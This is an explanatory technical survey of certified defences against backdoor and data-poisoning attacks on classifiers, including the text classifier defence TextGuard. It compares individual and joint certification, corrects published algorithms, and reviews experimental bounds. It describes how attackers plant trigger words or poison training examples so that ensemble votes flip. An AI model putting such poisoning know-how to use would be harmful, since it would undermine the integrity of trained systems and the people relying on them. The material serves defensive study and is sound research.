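With only two labels, a text survives Γ exactly when the number of groups in Γ that voted for the winning label is at most the text's certified size. For example, if seven groups vote five to two on a text, its certified size is 1, so it survives the corruption of any two groups as long as at least one of them voted for the losing label.

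If two trigger words fall into the same group, the attacker corrupts fewer than t groups. Researchers don't need to check these smaller sets separately. Adding a group to Γ never increases y's lead, so a text that survives a set of t groups also survives every smaller set inside it.

The resulting bound covers every trigger of up to t words. Whichever words the attacker chooses, at least one of the sets Γ that the researchers checked contains all the groups those words fall into. The accuracy under that attack is at least the share of texts that survive this Γ, and that share can't be lower than the minimum over all the sets checked.

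### Four texts and three groups

Suppose there are three groups, two labels (A and B), and four test texts whose correct label is A. The attacker may use one trigger word. The table gives the votes without a trigger and the worst case for each group the trigger could fall into.

| Votes of groups 1, 2 and 3 | Trigger in group 1 | Trigger in group 2 | Trigger in group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
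| A, B, A | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| B, A, A | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| A, A, A | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| **Texts still correct** | **2** | **2** | **2** |

For individual certification, a researcher reads along the rows and counts only the texts that stay correct in all three cases. Only the last text does, so the bound is 25%. For joint certification, the researcher reads down the columns and takes the lowest total, which is 2, so the bound is 50%. To reduce accuracy to 25%, the attacker would have to break the first three texts together, and no single group does that.

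Now suppose the votes on each of the first three texts are A, A, B. If the trigger falls into group 1 or group 2, all three can be misclassified, and only the last text is sure to stay correct. If it falls into group 3, all four stay correct, but the attacker would not choose that group. The lowest total is 1 correct text out of 4, so both methods certify an accuracy of 25%.

The two versions have the same vote counts, with three texts won two to one and one won three to nil, so their certified sizes are also the same. They differ in whether the mistakes are spread across the base classifiers or all made by one. A researcher who recorded only the certified sizes, without the individual votes, could not tell the two cases apart and would get a bound of only 25% in both.

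*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger et al., 2022) describes the same limitation for classifiers that make many predictions from one input, such as a label for every pixel of a photograph. Suppose we know only a radius for each prediction, within which changes to the photograph can't affect it. Any single change of the largest permitted size then lies outside all the smaller radii at once, so certifying the predictions together gives the same count as certifying them separately. Certifying them together can help only if we also know which parts of the input each prediction depends on. In a voting ensemble, the record of each model's votes contains that information.

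### Why the joint bound is never lower

The table for the four texts also contains the general proof. Imagine a table with one row for each test text and one column for each set Γ. Write 1 in a cell if the text is correctly labelled and survives that Γ, and 0 otherwise. Individual certification counts the rows that contain only ones, and joint certification takes the smallest column total. A row of ones adds 1 to every column, so each column total is at least as large as the number of such rows. The joint bound is therefore at least as high as the individual bound. Schuchardt and colleagues write the same argument as an inequality:

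minimum over attacks of (the sum over predictions) ≥ sum over predictions of (the minimum over attacks)

On the left, the attacker chooses one attack for all the predictions. On the right, the attacker chooses a new one for each.

The proof assumes, without showing it, that a correct text's row contains only ones exactly when its certified size is at least t. One direction is easy to show. If the certified size is at least t, the label stays the same even when y loses t votes and a rival gains t. No set of t groups can shift the votes further against y, so the row contains only ones.

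For the other direction, suppose the certified size is less than t. If at least t groups voted for y, the attacker can choose all of Γ from those groups. Then y loses t votes, its closest rival gains t, and the text fails. If fewer than t groups voted for y, the attacker can include all of them in Γ. That leaves y with no votes and a rival with at least t, so the text fails in this case too, and the row contains a zero in both cases.

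The two methods therefore agree when the test set contains a single text, because the smallest column total is then the smallest entry in one row. Chen and colleagues observe the same of their own joint method, which covers attackers who poison whole training examples.

They also describe an intermediate method for test sets too large to certify in one go. They split the set into batches, certify each batch jointly and add up the results. The total is still a valid lower bound, since allowing a different worst attack for each batch only helps the attacker. Batches of one text give the individual bound, and a single batch with all the texts gives the joint bound. In the four-text example, splitting the texts into two pairs doesn't improve on the individual bound, because some group can break any two of the first three texts together. Putting those three into one batch and the last text into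 another gives the full 50%.

Joint certification doesn't raise the largest trigger size that an ensemble can withstand. Once the attacker controls t groups, y has at most m − t votes left, and the attacker can give all t corrupted votes to one rival. If t is more than half of m, the rival wins on every text for every choice of Γ, so every cell in the table and both bounds are 0. For example, seven groups still can't certify a trigger of four words. Chen and colleagues likewise prove that, for poisoned training examples, nothing is certifiable once the attacker can reach more than half of the base classifiers.

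Below that limit, the joint bound can be positive where the individual bound is zero, as in the two-input example from Jia and colleagues. At the limit, with seven groups and a three-word trigger, a text survives Γ only if the other four base classifiers all labelled it correctly. The individual bound is the share of texts that all seven base classifiers get right. The joint bound is the share that four of them all get right, taking the four for which that share is lowest.

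### How much there is to gain

The average column total limits how far the joint bound can rise, because the smallest column total can't be larger than the average. The average depends only on how many of the sets Γ each text survives.

With seven groups, two labels and a one-word trigger, a text with at least five correct votes stays correct whichever group the attacker corrupts, so individual certification already counts it. A text with three or fewer correct votes is already misclassified, so neither method counts it. Joint certification can therefore add only texts with exactly four correct votes. Such a text stays correct if the trigger falls into one of the three groups, out of seven, that already voted wrong. Joint certification can therefore add at most 3/7 of the share of texts with four correct votes.

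The same calculation works for longer triggers. The next table shows the results for the 100 sentences from the earlier example of individual certification, leaving out the 20 with the wrong label.

| Correct votes | Sentences | Share of sets survived, t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 3/7 |
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 11/21 | 1/7 |
| 4 | 15 | 3/7 | 1/7 | 1/35 |
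| **Individual bound** | | **65%** | **45%** | **20%** |
| **Joint bound, at most** | | **71%** | **57%** | **34%** |

For a one-word trigger, the ceiling is 65 + 15 × 3/7 = 71.4 sentences, which rounds down to 71. Whether the ensemble reaches it depends on how its mistakes are distributed. The 15 sentences won four to three have 45 wrong votes in total. If these are spread as evenly as possible over the seven groups, each group is wrong on at least six of the 15 sentences. At least six then survive whichever group the attacker corrupts, and the joint bound is 71%. If the same three groups are wrong on all 15, the attacker can break all 15 by corrupting one of the other four groups. The joint bound is then 65%, the same as the individual bound.

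Two ensembles can have equally accurate base classifiers and the same individual bound but different joint bounds. The joint bound is higher for the ensemble whose base classifiers make their mistakes on different texts.

The ceiling leaves more room for improvement as the trigger gets longer, from 6 percentage points for one word to 12 for two and 14 for three. The actual gain may not grow in the same way, because a longer trigger gives the attacker more sets of groups to choose from. There are seven ways to corrupt one group but 35 ways to corrupt three, and with more possible sets, it is more likely that one of them does far more damage than average. Chen and colleagues give this explanation for their own experiments, where joint certification generally recovered a smaller share of the predictions that individual certification had counted as breakable as the attacker reached more base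 classifiers.

### A corrected algorithm

The calculation needs no extra training, only the same recorded votes as individual certification. Pei and colleagues use joint certification for their main results, including the proved minimum of 56.2% on HSOL. In corrected form, the algorithm is:

```
Input:  the vote of every base classifier on every test text,
        the true labels, the number of groups m, the trigger size t

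lowest = number of test texts
for each set Γ of t groups out of m:
    count = 0
    for each test text x:
        y = winning label on x when all m groups vote
        if y is the true label of x:
            kept  = votes for y from groups outside Γ
            rival = the largest value, over all labels c other than y, of
                    (votes for c from groups outside Γ) + t + I(y > c)
            if kept ≥ rival:
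                count = count + 1
    lowest = min(lowest, count)
return lowest ÷ number of test texts
```

On the four-text example, the count is 2 for each of the three sets, and the algorithm returns 2 ÷ 4, or 50%.

The algorithm printed in the TextGuard paper omits a division. It starts with a certified accuracy of 1, meaning 100%, and replaces it with the number of surviving texts whenever that number is smaller, without first dividing that number by the size of the test set. If two of four texts survive, the result stays at 100% because 2 is greater than 1. As printed, the algorithm can return only 0 or 1. Pei and colleagues report values in between, so the mistake is presumably in the write-up and not in the program they ran. Reimplementing the method as printed would still make a classifier look safer than it is.

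Lai and colleagues adapted the algorithm for ConceptGuard, their defence for image classifiers that work with named concepts, but their printed version has a different error. It does divide by the size of the test set, but inside the loop, so it divides the running minimum again for every set Γ. On the four-text example, the result goes from 1 to 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/64, and the algorithm returns 1.6% instead of 50%. The result is never higher than the true joint bound, but with a realistic test set it is practically zero.

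A second algorithm in the ConceptGuard paper ends by taking "the majority vote over all subsets" instead of the minimum, which would not give a guarantee. Suppose seven groups decide every test text by five votes to two, and the same two groups are wrong each time. Against a two-concept trigger, each text is still classified correctly for 11 of the 21 possible pairs of corrupted groups. That is a majority, so every text would count as certified. But an attacker who corrupts two of the five correct groups could make every text lose by four votes to three, so the true joint bound is 0%. Elsewhere, Lai and colleagues correctly say to take the lowest accuracy over all possible sets of corrupted groups.

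### The number of sets to check

The number of ways to choose t groups out of m is m! ÷ (t! × (m − t)!), where m! means m × (m − 1) × … × 1. For seven groups and a three-word trigger, there are 35 ways. For a test set of 2,485 posts, the size of HSOL's, the algorithm makes about 87,000 checks, each adding up a few votes.

Finding the worst set of groups quickly gets harder as the number of groups grows. When Pei and colleagues tested a defence that divides up training examples instead of words, they used 200 groups for the two smaller datasets. There are 1,313,400 ways to choose three groups out of 200, and going through 2,485 posts for each choice takes more than three billion checks, which a computer can still manage. But there are about 22 million billion ways to choose ten groups, so researchers have to use integer programming, which can find the worst set without listing them all.

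Two shortcuts reduce the computation before that point. Chen and colleagues leave out predictions that no attack within the budget can change, since these survive every set and only need to be counted once. Researchers can also sort texts by their pattern of right and wrong votes. With two labels and seven groups, only 64 patterns have a majority of right votes. Texts with the same pattern survive the same sets, so each set needs at most 64 checks, however large the test set is.

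Enumeration works for other kinds of budget too. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses it for image classifiers that learn each category from a handful of labelled examples. The attacker may tamper with a limited number of these examples. The researchers list every way of dividing that number among the categories, count the test images whose label might change under each division, and subtract the highest count from the number of test images. With five categories and a budget of four examples, there are 126 divisions to check.

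They stress that individual and joint certification assume the same attacker, but individual certification doesn't require the attacker to divide the budget the same way for every image. Their joint method enforces this requirement only in part. For each image, it assumes that all the budget not spent on the image's own category goes to the most dangerous rival category, even if the division being examined sends it elsewhere. The bound remains valid but may be lower than necessary.

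### What the joint bound gives up

Joint certification tells developers at least how many texts will stay correct, but not which ones. In the four-text example, at least two will. One is always the text with three correct votes, and the other depends on which group the attacker corrupts. The joint bound therefore doesn't help people who care about a single decision, such as the loan applicants in Rosenfeld's example, who need the certified size for their own case. Developers can compute both the joint bound and the individual certified sizes from the same votes.

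The joint bound also applies only to the test set as a whole. The first two texts in the example make up half of that test set, but group 1 can break both, so their own joint bound is 0%. An attacker who wants good labels for the reviews of one particular film will choose a trigger that works on those reviews, even if it fails on the rest. To cover that case, researchers have to run the calculation again on those reviews alone. Chen and colleagues distinguish between an attacker who wants to change one particular prediction and one who wants to change as many as possible. Individual certification addresses the first and joint certification the second.

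The joint bound also depends on the attacker using the same trigger words throughout. An attacker can't get around this by planting several triggers and using a different one on each text, because the trigger size counts all the words used in the attack. In one of the attacks that Pei and colleagues test, each poisoned text contains a single word picked at random from "cf", "mn", "bb" and "tq". The trigger size is therefore four, and a bound for one trigger word, whether individual or joint, doesn't cover the attack. All four words appear in the training data and may corrupt four base classifiers, whose votes can then change on any text, whichever of the words it contains.

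In an evasion attack, the attacker might leave the training data alone and add one misleading word to each review, choosing whichever word works best on that review. Each added word still reaches only one base classifier, so the individual bound for one trigger word holds, but the joint bound doesn't because the words may fall into different groups. In the four-text example, the attacker could break the first three texts with three different words and reduce accuracy to 25%, half the jointly certified accuracy. If the attacker also poisons the training data with "cf", the attack can corrupt up to two groups for each text, so the individual bound for two words is the safe one to use.

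Retraining raises a similar problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that the collection to certify could be all the inputs a model labels at once or, if they arrive a few at a time, all the predictions it has made so far. This works as long as the same trained model made all the predictions. If the developers retrain every month on newly collected data, the attacker can plant "cf" one month and "mn" the next. Each month's predictions then need their own joint bound, and the bound for the year is only the sum of the monthly bounds.

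## How high is certified accuracy in experiments, and how much does joint certification add?

Against a single trigger word, TextGuard's certified accuracy ranges from about 36% to 75%, depending on the dataset. Pei and colleagues used joint certification on three datasets: SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), HSOL (toxic and harmless posts), and AG's News (108,000 training articles and 7,600 test articles in four topics). They tried three, five and seven groups on each dataset, and nine as well on AG's News.

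The table gives their results for a one-word trigger and a mixed-label attack, with three groups. It also includes two defences that split up whole training examples instead of words: Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation, and bagging, which trains each base classifier on a small random sample of the training set.

| Defence and share of training texts poisoned | SST-2 | HSOL | AG's News |
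|---|---|---|---|
| TextGuard, 1% | 39.0% | 62.3% | 75.9% |
| TextGuard, 10% | 36.2% | 60.1% | 75.0% |
| Deep Partition Aggregation, 1% | 0% | 12.4% | 0% |
| Bagging, 1% | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Deep Partition Aggregation or bagging, 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At the 10% poisoning rate on HSOL, Deep Partition Aggregation's bound is zero whether researchers certify the test posts individually or jointly, because the 582 poisoned posts are enough to reach all 200 parts of the training set. At 1%, its bound is low partly because each base classifier learns from only about 29 posts and is therefore weak. The comparison also favors TextGuard, because both rival methods are meant to withstand arbitrary changes to the poisoned texts, while TextGuard's figures cover one trigger word.

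Longer texts help TextGuard. With three groups, a base classifier gets about 13 words of an average news article but only six of an average SST-2 sentence. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because TextGuard does much better on HSOL than on SST-2, even though HSOL posts are shorter. Presumably a single offensive word is often enough to identify a toxic post, while whether a film review is positive depends on how its words combine. When Pei and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on SST-2 using only word counts, its accuracy was 80.7%, 11 percentage points below that of a classifier given whole sentences.

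### Which inputs the percentages count

All these figures are for test inputs outside the attacker's target class. The target label on HSOL was "toxic", so the HSOL figures cover only harmless posts that an attacker wants a filter to remove. Someone who wanted to get toxic posts past the filter would choose the opposite target, and certified accuracy on toxic posts could be quite different. Because only one class is scored, a useless classifier that labelled every post "harmless" would score 100% at every trigger size.

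Accuracy on both classes would help rule this out, but Pei and colleagues report it only for versions with refinements that the proof doesn't cover. The fully refined version labels 92.4% of HSOL's test posts correctly after training on clean data, compared with 95.4% for an ordinary classifier. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which proposes a competing defence, reports poor clean accuracy for TextGuard on three datasets and attributes it to splitting texts into groups.

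Three groups also work best against short triggers. On HSOL with 10% mixed-label poisoning, three groups give a certified accuracy of 60.1% against one-word triggers and 0% against two-word triggers. Seven groups lower the one-word figure to 56.2% but give 32.2% against two-word triggers and 12.3% against three-word triggers.

Wrong labels reduce certified accuracy more than that. If the attacker poisons 30% of the training posts instead of 10%, the seven-group figures fall to 22.5%, 11.8% and 3.5%. Even these are higher than the accuracy of an undefended classifier, which labelled only one harmless post correctly once the attacker had added a one-word trigger.

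### Individual and joint bounds on the same votes

Pei and colleagues compare the two methods directly on HSOL, using seven groups and a clean-label attack. The last column gives the difference between the highest and lowest joint bound across the three hash functions they used to assign words to groups.

| Trigger size | Individual | Joint | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain | Spread across hash functions |
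|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.43% | 64.17% | 2.74 | 4% | 3.38 |
| 2 | 33.25% | 40.02% | 6.77 | 20% | 5.07 |
| 3 | 10.79% | 15.30% | 4.51 | 42% | 3.94 |

The percentages correspond to whole numbers of posts out of 1,242, about half the test set. Joint certification certifies 34 more posts than individual certification at size 1, 84 more at size 2 and 56 more at size 3. The relative gain keeps growing because the individual bound shrinks faster than the joint one.

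These gains are well below the maximum possible. Without a trigger, the ensemble labels 1,030 of the posts correctly, and 763 of these are certified individually against one trigger word. With seven groups and two labels, the ensemble must have labeled the other 267 correctly by four votes to three. Joint certification can add at most three-sevenths of those 267 posts, which is 114, but it added 34. The same calculation gives a maximum of 221 extra posts for two words and 177 for three, and joint certification achieved roughly a third of the maximum at each trigger size.

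The shortfall at size 1 comes from one base classifier. Only 34 of the 267 narrow wins survive the worst choice of group, because the base classifier for that group voted correctly on the other 233. An average base classifier would have been right on about 153 of the 267. This one may be very good, or it may label most posts "harmless", which is always the right answer on this half of the test set. Either way, an attacker whose trigger word falls into its group can overturn all 233.

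Changing the hash function affects certified accuracy about as much as changing the certification method. At size 1, the joint bound is 64.17% with MD5 (the default), 62.56% with SHA256 and 60.79% with SHA1. This spread is larger than the gain from joint certification, but at sizes 2 and 3 the gain is slightly larger than the spread. MD5 gives the highest bound at size 1 but the lowest at size 3, where SHA256 reaches 19.24%.

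Each hash function requires training a new ensemble, but both bounds use the same ensemble's votes, so the spread doesn't cast doubt on the gain from joint certification. The size of the gain is hard to generalise, though, because the hash function determines which words share a group, and therefore which base classifiers make mistakes on the same posts. With SHA1 or SHA256, joint certification might have added twice as much or almost nothing. Pei and colleagues compared the two bounds only for MD5, on one dataset, with one number of groups.

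### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Attacks do far less damage in tests than the certificates allow. Pei and colleagues attacked TextGuard on HSOL with triggers whose words all fell into different groups, the most harmful arrangement for a voting ensemble.

| Trigger size | Clean-label, certified | Clean-label, under attack | Mixed-label, certified | Mixed-label, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
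| 1 | 64.2% | 91.7% | 56.2% | 92.8% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 91.2% | 32.2% | 83.2% |
| 3 | 15.3% | 87.3% | 12.3% | 76.8% |

With a one-word trigger, the difference is 28 percentage points for the clean-label attack and 37 for the mixed-label attack, although the paper describes it as "not that large" for small triggers. With a three-word trigger, the difference is 72 points for the clean-label attack and 64 for the mixed-label attack.

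The two figures in each pair don't bound the same worst-case accuracy, because only the attacked version has the refinements that lie outside the proof. One of these refinements gives every base classifier the whole test text. Pei and colleagues measured its effect using the trigger sentence "I watch this 3D movie", which has five words, too many to certify with seven groups. The attack succeeded on 10.4% of harmless posts against the refined version and on 78.3% after they removed only this refinement. Removing it also lowered clean accuracy from 91.6% to 82.0%.

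The certified version lacks this refinement too, so it might do much worse under attack than the table suggests. Its worst-case accuracy can't exceed its accuracy without a trigger, which is 82.9% for the clean-label attack, because an attacker can choose to do nothing. The worst-case accuracy of the certified version therefore lies between 64.2% and 82.9% for one trigger word, and between 15.3% and 82.9% for three. For the refined version, the tests show only that an attacker with three words can reduce accuracy to 87.3% or lower.

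A partition defence for models that generate text gives similar results. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes its certificates as conservative and also tests an ensemble of 20 models against an existing attack that tampers with 10% of the training data. When the attack targeted the subject "Tesla", it succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single small language model and 5.7% of the time against the ensemble. An attack designed for the ensemble might have succeeded more often.

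### ConceptGuard's missing figures

Lai and colleagues derive both bounds for ConceptGuard but report no values for either, only clean accuracies and attack success rates for triggers of 12 to 23 concepts. Their ensembles have at most ten groups and can certify against triggers of at most five concepts, so certified accuracy would be zero at every trigger size they tested. They nevertheless present a reduction of over 70% in the attack success rate as evidence about certified guarantees.

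The attacks' success rates are erratic. On animal pictures, the stronger of two attacks succeeded 63.8% of the time without a defence. With ConceptGuard, its success rate was 5.4% with four groups, 67.5% with five and 9.2% with six, so five groups gave no protection. This is probably because ConceptGuard regroups the concepts whenever the number of groups changes, so the trigger concepts may be concentrated in a few groups in one arrangement and spread over most of them in another. On bird photographs, with a 23-concept trigger and 2% of the training set poisoned, the weaker attack succeeded slightly more often against ConceptGuard (23.3%) than against the undefended model (20.4%).

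The published results imply a guarantee for small triggers, though Lai and colleagues don't calculate it. With six groups and clean training data, each base classifier mislabels between 10% and 11.4% of the animal pictures. If a trigger corrupts two groups, a picture is still classified correctly whenever the other four base classifiers are all right, because they outvote the corrupted two. The error rates of any four add up to at most 44.0%, so all four are right on at least 56.0% of the pictures, even if no two of them err on the same picture.

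The jointly certified accuracy against a two-concept trigger is therefore at least 56.0% if the attacker changes no labels, though the attackers in the paper's own experiments do change them. The exact figure is probably higher, because base classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult pictures. It could be computed from the recorded votes.

### Later comparisons of the two bounds

Individual certification is still in use. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) certifies each test example separately, giving a number of corrupted training examples that cannot change its predicted label. Some other recent papers report both individual and joint bounds, though for attack budgets that are not measured in trigger words.

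Lai, Xue and colleagues (not the ConceptGuard team) gave their classifier ten labelled examples for each of five categories and let the attacker tamper with up to five of these 50 examples. Two of their datasets contain photographs, and the other two contain scientific papers linked by citations. Each table cell shows the individual bound, then the joint one.

| Tampered examples | CIFAR-FS (photographs) | Tiered-ImageNet (photographs) | Cora (papers) | CiteSeer (papers) |
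|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99%, 99% | 96%, 97% | 61%, 67% | 58%, 62% |
| 2 | 99%, 99% | 93%, 95% | 50%, 58% | 51%, 59% |
| 3 | 96%, 97% | 85%, 91% | 37%, 46% | 41%, 55% |
| 4 | 90%, 94% | 71%, 85% | 24%, 41% | 15%, 31% |
| 5 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

With four tampered examples, joint certification adds between 4 and 17 percentage points, and on CiteSeer it doubles the bound. The small gain on CIFAR-FS is weak evidence against the method, because the classifier's ordinary accuracy there is 99% and joint certification could add at most nine points to the individual bound. With five tampered examples, both bounds drop to zero, as TextGuard's do when the trigger gets too long. The results for each dataset come from a single draw of categories and examples, so, like the HSOL comparison, they don't show how much the gain varies.

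Joint certification adds more for classifiers that label the nodes of a network. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) tests several such classifiers, trained on 20 labelled papers from a citation network with two categories. If an attacker may change four of the 20 labels, individual certification can't guarantee a single prediction for any of the graph-based classifiers, while joint certification guarantees that more than 40% of predictions stay the same for each graph-based classifier compared.

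That 40% includes wrong predictions and may be less reassuring than it looks. With two categories, an attack that made the classifier give every paper the same label could make it useless while leaving nearly half of its predictions unchanged. Whether predictions are certified individually or jointly can also change which classifier looks best. With two changed labels, a design called APPNP has the highest individual bound, while another, SGC, has the highest joint bound.

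*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) reports an even larger difference for an attacker who adds 140 nodes to the CiteSeer network. Individual certification guarantees 0.0% of predictions, and joint certification guarantees 73.0% or 81.2%, depending on which of two approximations the researchers use. Such differences are largest where the individual bound has already reached zero. For smaller attacks the individual bound is still useful, and the paper recommends combining it with joint certification.

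## How is it done when the attacker poisons whole training examples?

In TextGuard, a trigger word can reach only one base classifier, so an attack is a choice of groups, and researchers can check every choice. The effect of a poisoned training example is harder to determine, because the example may reach several base classifiers or affect only the test inputs that resemble it. When the budget is the poisoning size, researchers must first work out which votes each training example can change, which depends on how the classifier learns.

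### When the training examples vote

Jia and colleagues introduced the terms "individual certification" and "joint certification" in their work on radius nearest neighbours, a classic method that trains no base classifiers. To label a picture of a handwritten digit, the program finds every training picture within a fixed distance r of it. Each neighbour counts as one vote for its own label, and the program chooses the label with the most votes.

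An attacker who poisons one training example changes at most one voter. The most harmful change replaces a neighbour that votes for the winner with one that votes for the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If the winning label a has s_a votes and the runner-up b has s_b, the prediction is sure to survive a poisoning size of e as long as

2e < s_a − s_b + I(a > b)

The last term handles ties, which here go to the higher-numbered label. The reasoning is the same as for a voting ensemble, but each vote is harder to attack. In Deep Partition Aggregation, a modified example can corrupt two base classifiers, so the same lead protects against only half as many modified examples.

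For joint certification, Jia and colleagues treat the votes an attacker adds differently from those the attacker removes. With a poisoning size of e, the attacker can modify e examples, which gives e additions and e removals. A single added example may lie within distance r of many test inputs and give the same rival label an extra vote on all of them. They therefore assume the worst case, in which all e additions count for the strongest rival on every input.

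Removals don't stretch as far. To take a vote away from "seven", the attacker has to remove a training picture labelled "seven", and that costs the label "four" nothing. Two test inputs with different predicted labels therefore compete for the attacker's removals. After the e additions, the number of removals the attacker still needs to change one prediction is at least

n = s_a − s_b − e + I(a > b)

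or zero if this is negative. An input that the classifier already gets wrong also needs zero.

When the test inputs in a batch all have different predicted labels, the removals needed for each input add up, and the total can't exceed e. The attacker does best by starting with the inputs that need the fewest, so researchers can sort the batch by n and add up the values from the smallest until the next one would push the total above e. The attacker can't break more inputs than the number added up this way. At least as many inputs as remain in the batch will therefore stay correct, though they may not be the same ones. This is Theorem 3 in the paper.

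Suppose the classifier correctly labels one picture "four" and another "seven", each with a lead of five votes, and the attacker may poison three examples. Three modifications can turn a lead of five into a deficit of one, so neither picture is safe on its own and the individual bound is 0. To break both, the attacker would first use the three additions to cut both leads to two, and would then need at least two removals for each picture, or four in total. Only three are available, so at least one picture stays correct and the joint bound is 1/2.

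The printed theorem sorts the inputs by their lead and leaves out the tie term, which can produce a bound that is too high. Suppose both pictures have a lead of six, and the poisoning size is still three. The picture whose label loses ties needs three removals, so the attacker can break it. The other, whose label wins ties, needs four. Because the leads are equal, the sum can start with the picture that needs four, which is more than the poisoning size, so the theorem certifies both. Sorting by n avoids this mistake.

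The argument fails for k nearest neighbours, the better-known version of the method, in which exactly k training examples vote on each input. An added example close to a test input pushes the most distant neighbour out of the vote. The winning label can then lose a vote even though the attacker removed no example with that label. One added picture could push out a "four" near one test input and a "seven" near another, so the attacker no longer has to choose between the two inputs. For this version, Jia and colleagues certify test inputs only one by one.

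### Sorting test inputs into batches

A batch can contain only one input for each predicted label, so with ten digits it holds at most ten pictures. To cover a whole test set, Jia and colleagues divide it into batches and add up the number of correct predictions guaranteed for each (Theorem 4). The total is valid but pessimistic, because it lets the attacker use the full budget separately against every batch.

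The bound depends on which inputs are batched together. Random batches waste places on inputs whose result would be the same in any batch. The method ISLAND, short for "isolation and division", first sets these inputs aside. It counts an input as correct if it is safe on its own. It counts an input as lost if it is already wrong or if the attacker can make it wrong with additions alone. ISLAND then builds each batch from the remaining inputs by taking the one with the largest n for each predicted label.

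The attacker can break any one of the remaining inputs by targeting it alone, so it can break at least one in every batch. Joint certification can therefore save at most nine-tenths of these inputs when there are ten labels, and at most half when there are two.

Putting the largest values together is a reasonable rule, but it doesn't always certify the most inputs. Suppose e is 7, and the two inputs predicted "four" need 6 and 2 removals, as do the two predicted "seven". ISLAND puts the two inputs that need 6 removals in one batch and the two that need 2 in another. The attacker can break only one input in the first batch but both in the second, so one input out of four is certified. If each batch instead had one input that needs 6 removals and one that needs 2, breaking a whole batch would take 8 removals. One input in each batch would then survive, so two out of four would be certified.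 Jia and colleagues list better ways of grouping inputs as future work.

On MNIST, with 1,000 poisoned training examples, Jia and colleagues report that joint certification improves the certified accuracy of radius nearest neighbours by 15.1%. They don't specify whether this is in percentage points or relative terms, but percentage points are much more likely, because they also report that radius nearest neighbours is "40.8% higher" than Deep Partition Aggregation at the same poisoning size. Their version of Deep Partition Aggregation divided the training set into 2,500 parts, and 1,000 modified examples can corrupt 2,000 of them. Its certified accuracy must therefore be zero, so the 40.8% can't be a relative increase. This means that radius nearest neighbours had a certified accuracy of 40.8% with joint certification and about 25.7% when inputs were certified one by one, a relative increase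 of almost 60%.

The gain is large, but the method works only if pictures that are close together usually show the same thing. On CIFAR-10, whether they do depends on how the program describes the pictures before measuring distances. When Jia and colleagues used descriptions from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with captions, the certified accuracy of k nearest neighbours at 500 poisoned examples rose by 43.0%, presumably again in percentage points. The guarantee then also assumes that nobody has poisoned CLIP. Chen and colleagues doubt that nearest-neighbour methods will work for large tasks where examples with similar labels aren't close together.

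The same calculation covers backdoor attacks, but only for one trigger at a time. Jia and colleagues put a white square in the bottom right corner of every test picture and count the votes on the altered pictures. The resulting bound holds for that trigger however the attacker poisons up to e training examples. A different patch could give a picture different neighbours, so researchers would have to count the votes again. TextGuard's bound, by contrast, covers every trigger of up to t words and any number of poisoned texts in a clean-label attack.

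### When base classifiers share training examples

In bagging, one training example may be in the random samples of several base classifiers, and poisoning it corrupts all of them. In the earlier case of four texts and three base classifiers, an attacker who could corrupt one base classifier could cause only two texts to be misclassified. If two base classifiers had a training example in common, poisoning it could cause all four texts to be misclassified, and the joint bound would fall from 50% to 0%.

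Chen and colleagues find the worst attack with an integer program, a standard form for problems in which a computer must make many yes-or-no choices. Here there is one choice for each training example i: P_i is 1 if the attacker modifies it and 0 if not. Let S_i be the set of base classifiers that learned from example i, and let C be the set of all base classifiers that learned from at least one modified example. The program is:

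```
choose    P_i = 0 or 1 for every training example i
maximise  the number of test inputs for which some rival label c has
          (votes for y from outside C)
              < (votes for c from outside C) + |C| + ½ × I(c < y)
such that the sum of all P_i is at most e
```

As before, y is the winning label without the attack, and |C| is the number of corrupted base classifiers, all of which may vote for c. Because votes are whole numbers, the half vote only breaks ties, in favour of the lower-numbered label.

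The maximum is the largest number of predictions that one attack can change. Subtracting it from the size of the test set gives the number of predictions that must stay the same, right or wrong. For certified accuracy, researchers run the program only on the inputs that the ensemble labels correctly:

certified accuracy = (number of correct inputs − largest number of these that one attack can change) ÷ number of test inputs

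TextGuard's joint bound is a special case in which each P_i stands for a trigger word instead of a training example. Every S_i then contains only the base classifier for that word's group. Choosing t words corrupts at most t base classifiers, and the attacker can corrupt any t of them by picking one word from each of their groups. The enumeration algorithm can therefore search over sets of t groups instead of sets of words. Partitioned training sets work the same way, except that a modified example counts as two choices.

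### Why the program is hard to solve

Chen and colleagues describe the program as NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. To prove this, they rewrite it as a standard integer program and point out that such programs are hard in general. This doesn't prove that the program is hard, because easy problems can also be written as integer programs. They would need to show that a problem already known to be hard can be rewritten as this one.

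The problem is NP-hard even for one test input. Suppose there are two labels and all the base classifiers agree on the input. The attacker then has to corrupt about half of them, and so needs to find e training examples that together appear in enough different samples. This is the maximum coverage problem, an NP-hard problem in which a few overlapping sets must be chosen to cover as many items as possible. Chen and colleagues make this connection when they calculate how many poisoned examples bagging can withstand.

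They use a commercial solver and give it two seconds for each test input, or 20,000 seconds for a test set of 10,000. If the solver runs out of time, it can return the best attack it has found and an upper bound on the damage any attack could do. A valid certificate has to use the upper bound, because the solver may have missed a worse attack. The certified number is then correct but may be much too low. Longer time limits help little, since each doubling of the time on CIFAR-10 added roughly the same number of certified predictions.

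Dividing the test set into batches of Δ inputs works better. For a fixed Δ, the total time grows only linearly with the number of test inputs. The resulting bound is looser than an exact solution for the whole test set would give. Setting Δ = 1 certifies each input individually.

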